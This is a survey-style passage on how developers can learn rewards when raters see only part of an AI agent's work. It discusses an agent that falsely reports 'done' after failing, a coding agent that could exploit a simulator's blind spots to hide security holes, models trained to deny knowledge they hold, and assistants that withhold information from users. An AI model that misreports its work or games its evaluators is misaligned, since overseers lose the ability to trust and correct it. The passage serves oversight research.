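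The developer can check fewer reports if each check changes the score by more. It can score every report at 6, then adjust each checked report by the difference between its true value and 6, divided by f, the fraction of reports checked. A false report then scores 6 − 16 = −10 on average, whatever f is. But if the developer checks only 1 per cent of reports, 99 out of 100 false reports still score 6 and the other scores −1,594. The scores are right on average but so noisy that training may need a very large number of tasks to learn from them.

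### Dividing a budget between cheap and reliable labels

If careful checks are expensive, a developer might combine a few of them with many quick judgements. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks with known answers. A half-billion-parameter model, trained on 8,000 correct answers per task, supplied the cheap labels. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned from these labels, followed by correct ones.

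They priced a reliable label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10, in a made-up currency, since reliable labels for hard tasks would cost far more. The table shows the best accuracy they reached within each budget, averaged over three tasks:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

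Buying only cheap labels worked best on very small budgets, where a handful of reliable ones taught the model too little, while buying only reliable labels worked best on large budgets. In between, a mixture was best, with roughly half the money spent on each kind at $257. Adding two worked examples to every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost. Spending the reliable labels on cases where the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at $257, but that gain was about as large as the variation between runs.

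The advice for small budgets doesn't apply to the ambiguity in "done" reports. Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels were right often enough to improve the model. But no number of ratings of "done" can distinguish a from b, so the developer needs at least one audit, however small the budget.

Mallen and Belrose's results are more relevant to a later step, training a model to recognise false reports from the agent's records. Even there, 87 per cent accuracy may not be enough. If 1 per cent of reports were false and the model were equally accurate on true and false ones, it would wrongly flag about 15 true reports for every false one it caught. They didn't test methods for reaching accuracies above 99 per cent, and they say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble those that challenge human experts.

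### Rating after the consequences

Raters may not need to inspect the work if they can wait and see how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the products' specifications. The shopper asks questions, buys one of three products or none, and rates the chatbot. In ordinary training, the rating comes straight after the conversation. In the new method, a model first simulates the outcome of the purchase, and the shopper sees that outcome before rating the chatbot.

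Liang and colleagues give a purchase a true utility of −1 if it doesn't meet the shopper's requirement. If it does, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing is worth 0. They trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons from a simulated shopper, with these results:

| When the shopper gave the rating | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
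|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the chatbot's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

They then had 200 people use two versions of a similar chatbot. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second. These people learned the real facts about the product, so the study tests the trained chatbots rather than the simulators. The only evidence about weaker simulators is the drop from 0.18 to 0.12 in the table.

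Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because what the chatbot tells the shopper doesn't affect those mistakes. Their theorem covers a different source of error, stopping the simulation after N steps. This shifts the gap between two options by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem does not bound the harm from a simulator that predicts the wrong outcome.

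The "done" example illustrates that harm. Suppose a simulator shows the wrong outcome one time in ten and the raters believe it. They will prefer a false report to an admitted failure about 10 per cent of the time, instead of almost never. A learner that ignores the simulator's mistakes infers values of about 2.2 for a success and −2.2 for a false report, instead of 10 and −10. It still ranks the outcomes correctly, as it would for any error rate below one half, but it underestimates the penalty for a false report by more than three quarters.

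A simulator's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones. The shopping chatbot only recommends products, so it can't change them to exploit a simulator that misjudges some of them. A coding agent, however, writes the program whose consequences the simulator has to predict. If the simulator overlooks a certain kind of security hole, programs with that hole look like successes and training doesn't penalize it. Feedback based on real consequences would avoid this problem, but a security hole may take months to cause visible harm.

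### Changing the environment

Sometimes the tasks lack the information needed to infer the reward, even if raters see everything the AI did. For example, every failed installation in a sandbox might print a long error message. Raters dislike these cases, but the learner can't tell whether they mind the failure or the message, because the two always occur together. Ratings from a second sandbox, where some failures print no message, would let the learner tell the two apart.

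Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for returns that are weighted sums of features. Suppose a second environment allows differences between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Then some false reward fits even unlimited feedback from the first environment but would be ruled out by feedback from the second. Much as in the proof of Lang and Forré's spanning condition, they find a change to the rewards that affects no comparison in the first environment but reverses one in the second.

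They also propose a method that repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints on the reward, then picks questions within the chosen environments in the same way. They tested it on two kinds of small grid world, each with 50 layouts, 10 of them held back for testing. With comparisons as feedback, the method used an average of 6.3 layouts of the first kind and 7.5 of the second. The learned rewards led to the best behaviour on the held-back layouts of the first kind and nearly the best on those of the second. Asking the same number of questions at random did worse than using the method.

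This method assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, so a developer can't use it as it stands to discover an unknown reward. But a developer could work out which differences an environment can produce before collecting any ratings, because that doesn't require knowing the reward.

The teacher also sees whole trajectories. When raters see only part of a trajectory, a new environment helps only if it changes what they believe. A second camera showing the gap between the robot hand and the ball would do this, and so would a coding platform that displays test results beside the agent's message. Such an environment works like an audit, as long as raters care about the same things there as elsewhere.

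### Asking the AI what happened

An agent often has information about its work that raters lack, so a developer could ask it for that information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the difficulty with this in 2021 and named the problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their distinction between a "direct translator", which faithfully reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. A human simulator's answer depends only on what the rater can already see, so it is the same for any two trajectories that look alike and adds no new equation, whereas a direct translator's answer can distinguish them.

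But the developer sees only the answer, which is one more unverified observation. Suppose raters who read "done" also see the agent's answer to the question "Did the work really succeed?", and think such answers are true 90 per cent of the time. A "yes" raises their confidence in the report from 80 to about 97 per cent, and the value they give it from 6 to about 9.5. If the agent can say "yes" after a failure without anyone finding out, the extra question increases the reward for lying. Friedl and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, also means feedback on the answers alone can't guarantee an honest agent.

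Researchers therefore test elicitation methods on models whose hidden knowledge they already know. *MechELK* (2026) looks for such knowledge in the internal activity of three open models. Its tests include 817 questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods, and 1,200 factual questions for models trained to answer wrongly while retaining the right answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques beat simple baselines at helping an auditor guess the fact.

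*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes instead that the developer tell the model during training how good the oversight of each answer is, from weak to strong. At deployment, the developer asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model might extrapolate correctly, or it might only learn to satisfy evaluators slightly better informed than those in training. To find out which, the developer still needs to audit some tasks where someone has established the truth by other means.

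### When showing less reveals more

More observation doesn't always teach an assistant more about what a person wants. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal but only the person knows what it is. They say an assistant interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative view.

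In one of their examples, a user chooses between two computers. The user cares a lot whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. The assistant doesn't know either preference and will later have to choose between the two types on the user's behalf. If both computers on offer have ordinary processors, the assistant learns only which brand the user prefers. If it makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it learns which type the user prefers. If the preferred type is worth 10 points and the preferred brand 1, the user loses at most 1 point from the trick, but would lose 5 on average if the assistant later had to guess the type.

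This incentive disappears if the user plays the game optimally, for instance by choosing the first computer, whatever is on offer, to signal a preference for graphics machines. But the user and the assistant would have to agree on that code in advance. The incentive also disappears if they can exchange messages freely. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real communication takes time and people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

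They find two other incentives to withhold information. An assistant that knows which versions of CUDA are compatible with the user's other software might hide the incompatible ones from a list, but it has no need to if it can tell the user directly. An assistant might also withhold details that would make the user more likely to choose badly. For example, a user must choose between two settings, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. If the user errs according to the standard choice model with β = 1, the expected result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This second incentive can exist even when neither side has private information.

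All of this assumes that the assistant already shares the user's goal, which training on partly informed ratings can't guarantee. An assistant that hides information to help may look the same as one that hides a failure. A developer who wants to learn a preference can ask openly about a hypothetical choice between the two types of computer instead of hiding information. Similarly, showing raters two successful tasks in full detail would reveal nothing about how much they mind a false report.

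### What each option requires

| Option | What the developer must know | What someone must observe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit selected reports | How far raters trust the report, unless audits cover every outcome behind it | At least one full record for each undetermined dimension | Expert time, especially if failures are rare |
| Add cheap labels to reliable ones | Which labels are reliable | The truth about a sample of tasks | Reliable labels, plus many cheap ones |
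| Rate after the consequences | How the simulator goes wrong, if there is one | The real or simulated outcome | A long wait, or building and checking a simulator |
| Vary the environment | Which differences each environment can produce | Tasks in which those differences are visible | Building the environments |
| Ask the AI | How often its answers are true | The truth about enough tasks to test the answers | Little per question, but the tests need audits |
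| Ask about staged or hypothetical cases | Which comparison the ratings leave open | Nothing new about the agent's work | Very little, but it misses unforeseen failures |

A developer with little money could start with the last row, since one staged false report is enough to show whether raters prefer an honest admission. The developer could then audit random tasks for failures that nobody thought to stage. If 300 random audits turn up no new kind of failure, and the auditors would have noticed one, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that such failures affect fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. That figure applies only to the audited agent, so the developer has to start counting again after any further training.
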